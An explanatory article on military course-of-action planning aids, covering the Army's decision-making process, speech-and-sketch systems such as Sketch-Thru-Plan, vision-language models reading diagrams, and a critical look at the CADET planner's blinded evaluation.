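# Interfaces for commanders' decisions: drawing a plan or choosing among machine-generated options

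## What does a commander decide, and what does a planning aid do?

A military planning aid is software that helps a commander or staff create, detail, compare or check plans. People and software divide this work in two main ways. In sketch-based planning, a person draws the plan on a digital map, and the software interprets the drawing and works out the detail. In option presentation, the software generates and displays one or more plans for a person to accept, change or reject.

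A commander is an officer who has authority over a unit and answers for what it does. Staff officers gather information for the commander, work out plans and write the orders. A brigade, which has thousands of soldiers and hundreds of vehicles, is commonly the lowest level of the US Army with its own planning cell.

In an invented example, a brigade of three battalions is on the west bank of a river, and an enemy battalion holds a hill on the far side. The brigade's higher headquarters, a division, orders the brigade to cross at 0600 tomorrow and take the hill so that a second brigade can pass through and continue east. The northern crossing site has a good road but is in full view of the hill. Woods hide the southern site, but its banks are soft and the approach is long. The brigade's engineers have one floating bridge.

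### From mission to order

A US Army brigade turns the division's order into its own through the Military Decision Making Process (MDMP). Field manual FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (US Army, 2022), sets out the doctrine, and Kuczynski's *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023) treats it as the reference for staffs in training. The US Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) gives more detailed working instructions and dates from when the process was still in an older manual, FM 6-0.

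The process has seven steps. On receiving the mission, the staff collect maps and orders and divide up the available time. In mission analysis, they work out what the division wants, what the enemy and the ground allow, and which resources are missing, such as a bridge. At the end of this step, the commander issues an intent, typically three to five sentences that give the operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state. Here it might read, "Open a route east for the second brigade. Take the hill and keep the bridge standing. Finish with the enemy's guns unable to reach the crossing."

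The commander issues planning guidance along with the intent, and can use it to name plans the staff should study and rule out others. The commander therefore does much of the deciding before anyone has drawn a plan.

The third step is to develop courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for accomplishing the mission. Each sets out the forces, their tasks, and the places, times and reasons. The brigade might cross in the north under smoke and attack the hill head-on, or pretend to cross in the north while its main force crosses in the south and attacks from the flank. The staff keep a COA only if it is feasible with the resources at hand, acceptable in its risks and likely losses, suitable to the problem, distinguishable from the other COAs, and complete. A plan to put floating bridges across at both sites is not feasible because the brigade lacks the resources.

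Planners also check force ratios, though the US Army calls such comparisons "subjective at best". The Army gives 3 to 1 as the historical minimum for a deliberate attack. Three battalions against one meet that ratio only if all three attack the hill. A diversion in the north takes one of them away, so planners must make up the missing strength in another way, such as with artillery, or accept the risk.

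After a briefing, the commander keeps some COAs for further study, rejects others, or builds a new one out of parts. The fourth step, COA analysis, tests the COAs that remain. Its best-known form is wargaming, in which the staff gather round a map and talk through the operation in turns, each made up of an action, an enemy reaction and a counteraction. For example, the brigade starts its bridge in the south, the enemy shells the site, and the brigade's artillery fires on the enemy's guns. The staff see from this that someone has to locate those guns beforehand, and they add the task to the plan.

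The staff next compare the COAs against criteria that the commander approved during mission analysis, before anyone had a preferred COA. One criterion might be the number of hours until the second brigade can cross. The commander then approves a COA, and the staff write the order. The commander makes some decisions during the battle, such as when to commit the reserve, and the staff record beforehand the conditions that should trigger them.

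The British Army arranges the work differently, as a combat estimate of seven questions, and the commander states the effects they want to have on the enemy at the third. Other allied procedures are closer to the American one. For example, staff officers following the handbook of CIMIC-COE, a NATO-accredited centre for civil-military cooperation, also work through mission analysis and course of action (COA) development.

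### Sketch, statement and matrix

Planners express a COA in two documents, a sketch and a statement. The sketch is a map drawing showing the terrain that matters, friendly and enemy units as standard symbols, and the plan's tasks and control lines. In the sketch for the southern crossing, a double-headed arrow marks the main attack on the hill and a single-headed arrow marks the supporting attack in the north.

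A drawing shows place and direction well but purpose poorly. The northern arrow looks the same whether the battalion is there to hold the enemy's reserve in place or to capture the northern road for later use. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) tested an early set of planning aids with Army officers and note in *AI on the Battlefield* that a reader cannot easily infer purpose from a sketch. Purpose therefore goes into the COA statement, the text that accompanies the sketch, usually after the words "in order to", as in "Second Battalion attacks at the northern site in order to keep the enemy's reserve away from the south." The statement also gives timing that would be awkward to draw.

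The missing purpose matters once the fighting starts. Forbus, Usher and Chapman explain in *Sketching for Military Courses of Action Diagrams* that subordinates who know the reason for a task will drop it if it no longer serves that reason, and do something that serves it better. Suppose the enemy's reserve has already driven south before the northern attack begins. A battalion commander who has the arrow but not the sentence giving its purpose can't see that the attack has lost its point, and attacks anyway. A planning aid that takes in only the arrow lacks the same information.

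Adding more to the sketch does not solve this, because a crowded sketch becomes unreadable. The US Army advises planners to draw only the control measures that the statement mentions.

The third document, the synchronization matrix, records the result of the wargame. It is a table of who does what when, with time in columns and functions such as manoeuvre or logistics in rows. In the Army's example for a brigade, each column covers a six-hour turn and is split into action, reaction and counteraction. The rows list enemy units, the brigade's own battalions, artillery, engineers and supply, along with decision points and risks. Reading down a column can show, for example, that the fuel trucks and the tanks both need the bridge in the same hour, which neither the sketch nor the statement would show. But the matrix has no map, and its cells leave little room to explain the reasons for each action.

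A plan laid out as a matrix may be hard to read for anyone who did not write it. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, a program that expands a sketch and statement into a detailed plan. Its users had some difficulty understanding the matrices it produced, although the layout was conventional. The developers suggest that a matrix works as shorthand for one's own thinking but much less well as a report of someone else's. They did not test this explanation, and CADET's matrices were also unusually large, which could account for part of the difficulty. If the explanation holds, it is a problem for any planning aid, because users checking the machine's work must read a matrix they did not write.

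### The cost of planning by hand

According to Rasch and colleagues, a brigade's primary staff of four or five officers, supported by a larger subordinate staff, takes two to eight hours to do the detailed analysis. Kott and colleagues estimate that one synchronization matrix takes about 16 person-hours. Nobody had logged the hours, so they relied on what participants and observers of similar exercises remembered as typical, and the figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

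The Army's planning factors give a similar result. The brigade at the river received its order at 0600, 24 hours before it must cross. A headquarters normally uses at most a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates, who must do their own planning, so the brigade staff has at most eight hours. By rule of thumb, half of that goes to the steps up to and including COA development, which leaves four hours for analysis, comparison, approval and writing the order.

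The US Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions in a wargame, another 30 to 45 for the first turn, and 30 for each turn after that. Wargaming a 24-hour operation in six-hour turns would therefore take two and a half to three hours, so one COA fits tightly into the four hours. Three COAs, each with its own full game, would take seven and a half to nine hours.

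Staffs save time by wargaming less thoroughly. They can wargame only the crossing site and leave out the march to the river and the fight for the hill, or a few senior officers can talk the plan through over a map in less detail. The quickest method is for the commander to order a single COA, wargame it mentally and give it to the staff to refine. The Army reserves this for severe time pressure and acknowledges that the plan then often rests on the commander's intuition and experience.

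Rasch and colleagues complain that manual work drastically limits both the number and the variety of options a staff can study. They were promoting a remedy, but the arithmetic supports their claim about number. Their claim about variety is weaker, because three versions of the southern crossing would take as much work to wargame as three plans with nothing in common. Software could help by reducing the work needed to develop each COA, or by supplying more COAs.

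### Two ways to divide the work

Sketch-based planning reduces the work of filling in the details of each COA. The commander or a staff officer decides to cross in the south, draws the arrows and states the purposes. The software then assigns supporting tasks to artillery, engineers and supply units, calculates movement times and losses, and adds likely enemy reactions. It thus does most of the MDMP's COA analysis. CADET works this way, and its developers treat inventing the COA as a separate, earlier problem. Rasch and colleagues also left that "highly creative step" out of their experiment.

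Option presentation begins one step earlier. People enter the goal, the forces and the limits, and the software develops the COAs. It may also test, score and rank them before anyone sees them. A human staff also presents options at a briefing and waits for the commander to choose, so that part is familiar. But the commander can ask staff officers why they dropped the northern site, and whether software can provide that explanation depends on its design.

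| MDMP step | Sketch-based planning | Option presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission, mission analysis | People | People, who also enter goals and limits as data |
| COA development | A person draws and words the plan | Software generates plans |
| COA analysis | Software fills in detail and enemy reactions; people check | Software may test its own plans; people check |
| COA comparison | People | People, often with scores or a ranking from the software |
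| COA approval | Commander | Commander |
| Orders production | People, starting from the software's detailed plan | People, starting from the chosen plan |

The commander approves the plan in both columns, so "the commander decides" describes both. They differ in who wrote the plan. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors made early in the MDMP grow more troublesome as planning continues. In sketch-based planning, the early error is likely to be the officer's. If the officer misjudges the southern banks, the software will build a detailed timetable on that mistake. In option presentation, the error may be in the goal as the software represents it. If someone tells the program to minimise the hours to the hilltop and doesn't mention the second brigade, nothing in that goal favours keeping the bridge standing.

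Many systems combine drawing a plan with choosing among generated options. An officer can draw the main attack and ask the software for several ways to support it. Software can also generate three plans, and the commander can then redraw the axis of one and have the program recalculate the rest. CADET's users can go back to the sketch or edit the detailed plan directly. Some programs only point out problems in a plan that a person has made. It is therefore safer to classify each function, rather than the whole product, by whether a person or the software produced the first version of the COA.

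Either arrangement can cause automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to assume nothing is wrong because it gives no warning, instead of checking other available information. For example, a commander might assume that the southern banks will bear tanks because the screen shows no warning.

### Speed, judged quality and outcome

Claims that a planning aid "works" can refer to three different measurements, and good results on one do not carry over to the others.

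Speed is the time it takes to finish a plan, in elapsed hours or person-hours. A trial that leaves out the time spent entering the sketch into the program or checking the output will make planning with the software look faster than it is.

Judged quality is the grade that experienced people give a plan after reading it. Kott and colleagues asked nine Army and Marine officers to grade plans. Such judges can spot a missing artillery task or an impossible march, but they cannot observe what the enemy would have done. A plan's appearance may also sway them, so the team made some of the handmade matrices look machine-made before the grading.

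Outcome is what happens when a force carries the plan out, in a simulation, an exercise or a war. It is the most important measurement and the hardest to obtain, since nobody can fight the same battle twice with two plans. Simulations can be repeated, but their results depend on their assumptions about the enemy and the ground. A single outcome is also weak evidence of a plan's quality, because a careless plan can succeed if the enemy abandons the hill overnight, and a careful one can fail if a bank collapses under the first tank. The US Army judges a plan by whether it helps people act effectively when the unforeseen happens.

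Faster planning can improve the outcome only if people use the saved time well. If software saves the brigade staff three hours and the order goes out three hours earlier, the battalions can rehearse the crossing in daylight. The battalions gain nothing if the staff spend those hours refining the matrix.

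## How does software turn a drawn plan into data?

Before software can fill in the details of a drawn plan, such as the march or the fuel requirement, it needs a list of the objects in the drawing. One entry might be a friendly tank battalion at certain coordinates with the task of attacking a certain hill. A scanned sketch doesn't provide this list because it records only where the ink is.

### Thousands of symbols from a few parts

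A unit symbol has a frame, whose shape and colour show which side the unit is on. A mark inside the frame shows the unit's role, such as infantry or medical. A mark on top shows its echelon, or size, from squad to corps, and labels beside the frame give its name. Planners can combine these parts into many different symbols. Forbus and colleagues used 14 types of friendly unit, seven echelons and three basic grades of strength in their software, which makes 294 possible symbols, not counting names. Sketch-Thru-Plan (STP), a later planning aid, recognises more than 4,000 configurations.

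The meaning of a mark also depends on its position. *A Sketch Recognition System for Recognizing Free-Hand Course of Action Diagrams* (Hammond, Logsdon and colleagues, 2010) explains that an X inside the frame stands for infantry, while Xs above the frame give the echelon. A minus sign to the right means the unit is below strength, and a dashed frame means planners only anticipate the unit.

Routes, boundaries and areas have no standard outline for a program to look up, because their shapes follow the terrain. After a program has identified every mark correctly, it must still record how the marks relate, such as which battalion attacks which hill and along which arrow.

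### One command, from pen to task list

Menus can produce this data, but slowly. Command Post of the Future (CPOF) was the US Army's main command-and-control system during the Iraq war, the software headquarters used to follow their units and share plans. MilitarySpot's *Mission Command Technology Set for NIE Evaluation and Future Evolution* (2013) describes it as one of the first technologies to turn the markings on acetate map overlays into digital information. CPOF users work across three screens and drag items from one place to another. Ordering a company to patrol a route from 0800 to 1600 takes 11 steps, or about a minute for an experienced user.

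One remedy was to automate the steps. *Learning by Demonstration Technology for Military Planning and Decision Making* (2011) describes an addition to CPOF that lets users automate repetitive procedures by demonstrating them. Soldiers began using it in the summer of 2010.

Another remedy was QuickSet, a prototype that the Oregon Graduate Institute built in the late 1990s, which let officers speak and draw as they do over a paper map. In a 2006 version linked to CPOF, a user could give the same patrol order in one sentence while drawing the route, and the system processed it in six seconds. Cohen, McGee and Clow had four military personnel enter scenarios of their own design through QuickSet and through a standard graphical interface. With QuickSet they created each item 3.5 times as fast on average, including the time spent on errors, and they repaired errors 4.3 times as fast. Four people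 are too few to show how much the gain varies between users.

From 2009 to 2011, the company Adapx developed QuickSet into STP for Deep Green, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to simulate plans against likely enemy plans.

Suppose a staff officer wants to supply the main force across the river at the southern site. She has already placed a supply company on the map. She draws a line from the company to the river and says, "Main supply route alpha."

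If a user lifts the pen partway through drawing a mark, STP receives two strokes and has to determine whether they belong together. It adds a stroke to the current group if the stroke is close enough to the group and starts soon enough after the last one ended. The permitted distance grows with the size of the group, and users can set the time limit.

STP then looks for a frame, which would indicate a unit symbol. If the officer had drawn the supply company by hand, STP would have found its frame and used the usual positions of the marks inside and above it to separate them. It would have compared each part with stored templates, scoring the distances and angles between strokes. Her line has no frame, so STP tries to match it as a tactical graphic. It converts the ink into a graph, a set of line segments joined at nodes, and compares this with template graphs that can stretch and bend. A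 plain line could still be a route, a boundary or a phase line, which marks a stage of the operation.

The spoken words resolve this. STP's speech recogniser accepts only phrases that a grammar allows, and STP builds that grammar from the names and attributes in its symbol database. Several recognisers run at once with grammars for different situations. For example, when the officer draws a stroke over an existing symbol, STP activates a grammar of attributes, and she can say "strength reduced" to change that unit. A shorter list of permitted phrases leaves less room for confusion, but she has to use the official term, so "the road for the trucks" would probably fail. STP also ties speech recognition to contact with the screen, so she can talk to a colleague without creating symbols by accident.

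STP then combines the ink and speech, a step called fusion. The ink gives the place and shape, and the speech gives the identity. Each can also correct the other. If the speech recogniser returns both a route and an area as possible readings, the open line makes the route more likely. In tests of QuickSet, this mutual correction cut the error rate by 15% to 67%. In one example, three drawn objects showed that the user had said "boats", not "boat".

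The line is now an object with a type, a name and map coordinates, and STP can pass it to CPOF or a simulator. STP keeps a table of more than 150 tasks and the kinds of object each requires. A supply unit and a supply route fit the resupply task, so STP proposes "Resupply along Main Supply Route Alpha". If that is what the officer meant, she ticks a box, and STP adds the task to the task list and the schedule. She can then speak the start and end times or adjust them on a chart.

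In this narrow form of sketch-based planning, the officer makes the plan and STP produces a first interpretation of it. STP does not choose the southern site or invent an attack, and its developers say that it does not attempt automatic planning.

### Buttons instead of recognition

Forbus and colleagues built a planning aid that did not use symbol recognition. Forbus (2001) presents the early version, COA Creator, as one use of a general sketching architecture named nuSketch. COA Creator's successor was nuSketch Battlespace.

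To enter a line in nuSketch Battlespace, the officer selects its type from a bar of buttons, presses Draw, draws the line and presses the button again to finish. She can stop halfway to answer a question because the program doesn't use a timer to decide when the line is finished. To add a unit, she selects its type, echelon and strength, then makes a single stroke to set the symbol's position and size. An attack arrow takes two strokes, one for the axis and one for the width, and the program draws the rest. An earlier version made users draw the arrow's outline, which they strongly disliked.

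The developers also found that almost all their military experts hated drawing unit symbols. Those who had tried handwriting-style recognition particularly liked never having to redraw a symbol the computer had misread.

The officer also specifies who carries out each task, where and against what. The program ignores where she drew the task symbol. The developers had noticed that some experts draw a defence task around the place to be defended, but practice varied too much for the software to rely on it. In another dialog box, the officer records the task's purpose, which a drawn arrow doesn't show. The entry must begin with "enable", "prevent" or "maintain", followed by an actor, an action and an object. For example, she could record that the northern attack is meant to prevent the enemy's reserve from attacking the southern bridge.

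Once the meanings are settled, nuSketch Battlespace can work out which units are inside an area, what lies between two places and which unit is ahead on a route. It can also search for positions hidden from the enemy by combining the cover and visibility of different kinds of ground, or compare how soon two units could reach an objective. All of this depends on someone having entered the terrain, including the soft southern banks. *Analogical Learning in Tactical Decision Games* (2021) later used the same interface to turn tactical exercises into data for a program that learns by analogy.

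The evidence behind STP and nuSketch Battlespace conflicts on whether users want speech input. Serving personnel repeatedly told Forbus and colleagues that they would not use a system that required speech, partly because speech recognition worked poorly in noise and under stress. A decade later, most people who tried STP preferred to speak and sketch together. Speech technology had improved by then, and STP also lets people use only the pen or only menus. But the people who preferred speech and sketching had just tried a working system, and they might change their minds after a month in a crowded command post.

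Hammond and colleagues built a recogniser for 485 freely drawn symbols that was meant to work without speech or buttons. They tested it on 5,900 samples from eight researchers who had not supplied training data, and counted an answer as correct only if every detail was right, including text and position. The recogniser ranked the correct symbol first 84.4% of the time and in the top three 89.9% of the time. The correct symbol was in the top ten only 90.8% of the time, so about one symbol in 11 would need redrawing or some other repair. They had not yet tried the system with military experts.

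### What STP's tests measured

The US military ran several evaluations of STP, but the system's developers wrote the published account and trained the soldiers in the user trials.

In 2008, an evaluator chosen by DARPA tested sketch recognition without speech on 172 symbols. STP's algorithm ranked the correct symbol first 73% of the time. The next-best recogniser in the Deep Green programme, also built for these symbols, scored 57% on the same data. When people combined speech with sketching, an outside evaluator measured 96% accuracy.

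Users who speak a symbol's name usually draw only a point, line or area to show where it goes, so the software doesn't have to identify the symbol from the drawing. The rise from 73% to 96% therefore does not mean that the software had become better at reading drawings. The tests also took place before Adapx had finished STP, and they used far fewer symbols than the later system's 4,000 configurations. With more symbols, the software has more chances to confuse one with another.

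The developers also tested STP in noise. One man and one woman wore noise-cancelling microphones and gave 221 spoken and drawn commands in moving Army vehicles, where the noise averaged 76 decibels. STP interpreted 94.5% correctly. When they repeated the commands in a laboratory with recorded vehicle noise averaging 91 decibels, accuracy was 93.3%. The developers suspect that the microphones partly explain these results, since vehicle noise is loud but fairly constant. The tests included too few speakers to show how well STP handles different accents, and they did not reproduce the stress of combat.

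Between 2011 and 2013, 126 soldiers from four divisions took part in "user juries", in which the Army asks experienced soldiers for their opinion of a possible product. They knew either CPOF or the Army's command system for vehicles, or both. After 30 minutes of training on STP, they entered a COA sketch and filled in a questionnaire with five-point scales, rating STP above their previous systems in every area. This is good evidence that soldiers found STP easy to start using, but they were comparing half an hour's experience of it with their memories of older systems, and its developers had just trained them.

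The strongest test of speed, in January 2013, had 12 participants, all experienced CPOF users. Each entered the same COA sketch in both CPOF and STP, and the experimenters varied which system came first so that practice would not favour either. The developers report that participants created and placed symbols "235% faster" with STP. Taken literally, this means 3.35 times the speed, so ten minutes of work in CPOF would take about three in STP. If the developers meant 2.35 times the speed, as people sometimes do, it would take a little over four. Either way, the gain is large and similar to QuickSet's.

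The time saving applies only to placing symbols. Participants copied a finished sketch, so they did not have to think of a plan, assign its tasks or write an order. The developers say experts reported even larger savings in those other steps, but the experiment did not time them.

In a planning exercise, one expert team used STP and another used PowerPoint, which it preferred to CPOF. Afterwards, the PowerPoint team asked for STP in future exercises. That request is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the quality of either team's plans.

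### Errors in a whole sketch

A COA sketch has many symbols, so a program that reads each one with 96% accuracy can still misread some of them. In a sketch with 50 symbols, it would make two errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all 50 correctly is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%.

| Test | Correct at first attempt | Average errors in 50 symbols | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
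| STP, sketch alone | 73% | 13.5 | Almost zero |
| Hammond and colleagues, free drawing | 84.4% | 7.8 | 0.02% |
| STP, recorded noise | 93.3% | 3.4 | 3% |
| STP, moving vehicles | 94.5% | 2.8 | 6% |
| STP, speech with sketch | 96% | 2 | 13% |

The rows come from different symbols and users, so they show the size of the problem but don't fairly rank the systems. Real errors also tend to cluster. If STP misrecognizes one officer's pronunciation of "mechanized", it may get every unit of that type in her plan wrong and everything else right. Clustering leaves the average at two errors but raises the chance of a perfect sketch above 13%.

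These figures describe the sketch before the officer corrects it. If she catches nine errors out of ten, the average number of errors falls from two to 0.2, and the chance that the sketch has none rises to about 82%. Her checking therefore matters as much as a large improvement in the recogniser.

STP and Hammond's program both replace rough ink with a clean standard symbol, which can make checking harder. Suppose the officer draws a dashed frame for an enemy battalion that she only suspects is behind the hill, and the program reads the dashes as a solid line. The map now shows a confirmed battalion in the right place, with the right role and size. The clean symbol gives her no reason to look again, as the rough ink might have. Anyone who opens the plan later sees only the finished symbol. This risk follows from how the display works, but nobody seems to have measured how often it misleads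 users.

If STP mistakes the supply company for a medical unit, it may propose evacuating casualties along the supply route, and the officer will probably notice. If it records the company as a battalion, the error is harder to spot because both units fit the same task. The software would then plan with several times as many trucks as the brigade has.

STP's users can correct a misreading by repeating the command or picking from a list of alternatives. A help function shows which symbols the system can recognize. Hammond's program displays its leading interpretations as text with a small picture, and it can switch a clean symbol back to the original strokes. This lets an officer compare her drawing with the program's interpretation, although the developers included the feature partly for their own testing.

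The buttons in nuSketch Battlespace remove recognition errors but not selection errors. If an officer selects "company" when she means "battalion", the symbol looks just as neat but shows the wrong unit size.

### What became of STP

Cohen, Buchanan and colleagues (2013) reported in *Demonstration of sketch-thru-plan* that Sketch-Thru-Plan (STP) was on its way to military organisations for planning courses of action. Its users included the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory and the Army's centre for simulation and training technology. These organisations ran experiments and exercises, so their use of STP did not mean that every brigade had it. Reaching every brigade would have required STP to become an official requirement and displace something already in a budget set years in advance.

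STP survives as a commercial product. Hyssos Tech, which reached the semi-finals of the Army technology competition xTechSearch with STP, offers it as a planning program and as a component for other systems. Hyssos Tech's *Sketch-thru-Plan SDK* explains how programmers can connect their own software to STP, and still describes combining speech and ink and inferring tasks. That documentation is labeled "alpha", which usually means an early test release. Pkg Stats' *sketch-thru-plan-sdk*, a 2026 listing of the software kit, gives its version as 0.6.12. Hyssos Tech, which sells the product, claims that it now also generates synchronization matrices and parts of the written order with little extra input, and markets it as the basis for AI assistants in command systems.

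Sketching has not replaced office software. Hammond, Dean and Delts, who develop planning software for the US Army Corps of Engineers, write in *All According to Plan* (2025) that plans are still kept in Microsoft Office and PDF files, that moving their contents into tactical systems remains slow and prone to errors, and that no digital planning tool is yet in wide use. They have a product to promote, and they mainly discuss plans for whole theatres of war, which take two to three years to write. But they describe the same problem that QuickSet's developers set out to solve in the 1990s.

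### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could remove STP's requirement that officers remember official terms, such as the one for a supply route. STP's developers considered free dictation but expected that the military speech needed to train it would be classified. General models can already handle ordinary sentences, but it is less clear whether they can read hand-drawn COA sketches. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, so the evidence comes from other kinds of diagram.

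The closest military material is in *Enginuity* (2026), which tested models on engineering diagrams from US service manuals. The models found between 61% and 87% of the labelled components. Another language model graded their answers to 60 expert questions that required reasoning about the diagrams, and they scored only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5. The diagrams were printed, so the test did not involve reading handwriting.

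Relations between objects are a particular concern. *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (2024) found that models reliably identified the objects in artificial diagrams. They did better on relations when background knowledge could help them. A model that relies on such knowledge may read conventional plans better than unusual ones. It might mistake the northern diversion for the main attack because the north has the better road. Current models may do better than the older ones in that study.

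Models can also misread small marks that change a symbol's meaning. *Moving Pictures of Thought* (2025) tested models on five diagrams from the manuscripts of the philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who drew a closed line around a statement to negate it. Models sometimes took the line for emphasis or ignored it. A dashed frame around an enemy unit is a similarly small mark that greatly changes the meaning. The test used only five diagrams, however, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 25 out of 30.

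A fair test for military sketches could borrow from *ENC-QA* (2026), a benchmark on electronic sea charts, which also use standard symbols. It separately tests whether a model can name an isolated symbol, name one among overlapping marks, and match a label to the right feature. A COA test would also need hand drawing and tasks.

Models that work from a photograph also lack information that STP gets from the pen. STP receives each stroke separately, with its timing and its position on a known map. In a photograph, the ink is mixed with the printed map beneath it. HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute, lists shadows, distortion and variations in drawing style among other difficulties.

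One way around this is to give the model only part of the job. In *災害緊急時における地図自動解釈システム* (a system for interpreting maps in disasters), Li, Hiroi and Hatayama use a Gemini model to pick out the roads in a photograph of a hand-drawn map. Conventional algorithms then trace those roads as lines and match them to the real road network. A planning aid could likewise compare the officer's supply route with known roads and prompt her to clarify any stretch that matched none of them.

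## Are plans as good when an officer draws the concept and software fills in the detail?

Once the officer's sketch exists as data, software can work out the supporting tasks. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, does this for brigades and divisions. The company Carnegie Group began developing it in 1996. Officers graded its plans and plans by human staffs without knowing which were which, and gave the two sets similar marks. But the experiment was too small to show that the plans were equally good.

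### From a few tasks to several hundred

CADET starts from a list of units, map features and timing rules, plus 2 to 20 high-level tasks. These tasks can include actions the staff expect the enemy to take. For the river crossing, the tasks might be to feint in the north, cross in the south and seize the hill. A timing rule might require the feint to start between 30 minutes and two hours before the crossing.

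CADET has a procedure for each type of task that breaks it into smaller tasks. Kott and colleagues give the example of artillery laying a minefield. The procedure looks for a unit that can fire the mines, adds a move if the unit is out of range, and adds a resupply task if it is short of mines or fuel. It calculates how long the job will take from the number of guns, their rate of fire, and the size and density of the minefield.

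CADET adds about 10 to 20 tasks at a time, starting with the most important and those with the least flexible timing. It schedules each batch, finds routes and estimates losses and supplies before adding the next. This lets it fit later tasks around earlier ones, so it won't schedule artillery to support the crossing during an hour when that artillery is laying mines. The developers found that much larger or smaller batches produced worse plans. A finished plan can have up to 500 actions, and CADET took about 20 seconds to produce one on a laptop of the time.

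To estimate losses in an attack, CADET multiplies several constants by

(D / A)^0.41

where D is the defender's strength, adjusted for terrain and posture, and A is the attacker's strength. If the brigade sends one of its three battalions on the northern diversion, A falls by a third. The estimated share of the attacking force lost then rises by about 18%, if nothing else changes.

CADET estimates battle losses with a formula adapted from Trevor Dupuy's published work. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) explains that Dupuy's version gave results that users did not expect, so the developers adjusted it to match the judgement of panels of serving and retired officers. CADET's estimates therefore reflect those officers' judgement, including any mistakes in it.

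For some tasks, CADET also adds an enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction, as a staff does in a wargame. When the second brigade passes through the first near the hill, for example, both are vulnerable to artillery, so CADET checks for enemy guns within range. If it finds any, it adds an enemy barrage to the plan, followed by tasks to locate those guns and fire on them. It stops there because the developers found that a fourth move added detail without helping users, since too much by then depended on guesses about what would happen.

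CADET does not compare alternative moves for either side. If its rules predict a reaction that a competent enemy would avoid, a large part of the plan can be wrong.

Alexander Kott, one of CADET's designers, later wrote with Ownby that the program's apparent foresight is "largely an illusion", because CADET works backwards from key events that a person has already defined (*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, 2015). CADET also doesn't reason about deception. It can give a feint different supporting tasks from a real attack, but it can't estimate whether the enemy will believe the feint is the main attack.

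### Why the officer keeps the strategy

The developers considered game-theory methods, which would have let the program search for a strategy. They rejected these because the commander has already chosen a strategy, and a program that computes its own is hard to constrain to someone else's. The methods also suited movement and firing better than tasks such as coordination between units. The developers rejected another planning program partly because they doubted officers would accept counteractions without being able to follow how the program arrived at them.

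Because CADET leaves the strategy to the officer, its plan depends heavily on the officer's sketch, and the program does not look for a better one.

The officer also resolves most conflicts in the plan. If two battalions need the same bridge in the same hour and CADET can't schedule both, it finishes the plan anyway and highlights the conflict. The developers chose this over an automatic search for another solution because users often had information that the program lacked, or were willing to accept the risk. Sometimes the conflict showed that the original sketch needed changing.

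### The blinded comparison

Kott and colleagues collected the sketches from five brigade attacks in US Army exercises and the synchronization matrices the staffs had written by hand. They then ran CADET on the same five concepts. A retired Army officer reviewed the results and changed or deleted no more than 2% to 3% of the entries. Because each pair of plans shared a concept, the comparison tested only how well CADET and the staffs filled in the detail.

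The team prepared each of the ten matrices in two styles to hide who had made what. The machine-like style had standard abbreviations and correct spelling, while the human style had spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms. This gave 20 packages, each with a sketch, a statement and a matrix.

Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four packages from four different scenarios. They graded correctness and completeness from 1 to 10, and compared each plan with typical Army work. The instructions defined 5 as typical quality.

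CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Ground and colleagues add that CADET's average was higher in two scenarios, lower in two and equal in one. Both overall averages were below the score for typical work.

Kott and colleagues also report averages of 4.4 for CADET's plans and 3.9 for the human plans in their original styles, which seems to favour CADET. But the averages for the disguised plans, which can be estimated from the other figures, favour the human plans.

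| Who filled in the detail | Human style | Machine-like style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.9 | about 5.0 | 4.4 |
| CADET, with light editing | about 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Both sets scored higher in the machine-like style, by about 0.7 points on average. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it means CADET's lead in the undisguised comparison may have come from tidier presentation.

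Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saves time "without loss of quality", but their data can't establish that quality was unaffected. Nine judges graded four packages each, which gives 36 grades, or about 18 for each set of plans. The standard error of the difference is about 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18), or 0.67 points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.3 points either way. CADET's average was 0.2 points lower, so the results are compatible with its plans being anywhere from 1.5 points worse to 1.1 points better.

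The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the plans were equally good, and a drop of 1.5 points would matter on a scale where typical work scores 5. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 250 gradings, roughly seven times as many as the experiment had. Even these calculations treat the gradings as independent, although each judge made several and there were only five scenarios, all of them attacks. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that CADET's plans were much worse than the staffs' in those scenarios.

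CADET's plans did not get clearly higher grades, even though the software checks for mistakes that are common in manual analysis. Ground and colleagues list such mistakes, which include leaving units unused, assigning support from units that are out of range, and giving a unit more work than it can do. For example, people planning continuous drone coverage tended to forget the time each drone needs for refuelling and maintenance.

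One possible reason is that some judges strongly disliked CADET's larger matrices. Their comments suggest that they thought staff officers had wasted time on excessive detail. If so, hiding the plans' origin may have lowered CADET's scores, since nobody had spent time writing the extra detail.

### How much time CADET saves

CADET ran for less than two minutes per plan, and the retired officer's review took about 20 minutes. Together they took about 0.4 person-hours, one-fortieth of the rough estimate of 16 for a human staff. The developers left out the time needed to enter the sketch and statement because they expected staffs to receive both in digital form.

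If one officer needed an hour to enter them, the total would be 1.4 person-hours and the saving about 11-fold. The saving in elapsed time is also smaller than the saving in labour, because four or five officers share the manual work. They would finish in three to four hours, compared with about 22 minutes for CADET and its reviewer, excluding data entry.

### Officers use the tools themselves

In fiscal year 2000, the US Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory ran an experiment in which officers did the whole job, including the sketch. They used the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System (ICCES), which linked CADET to COA Creator, the sketching program from Forbus's group, and to a tool for entering the COA statement.

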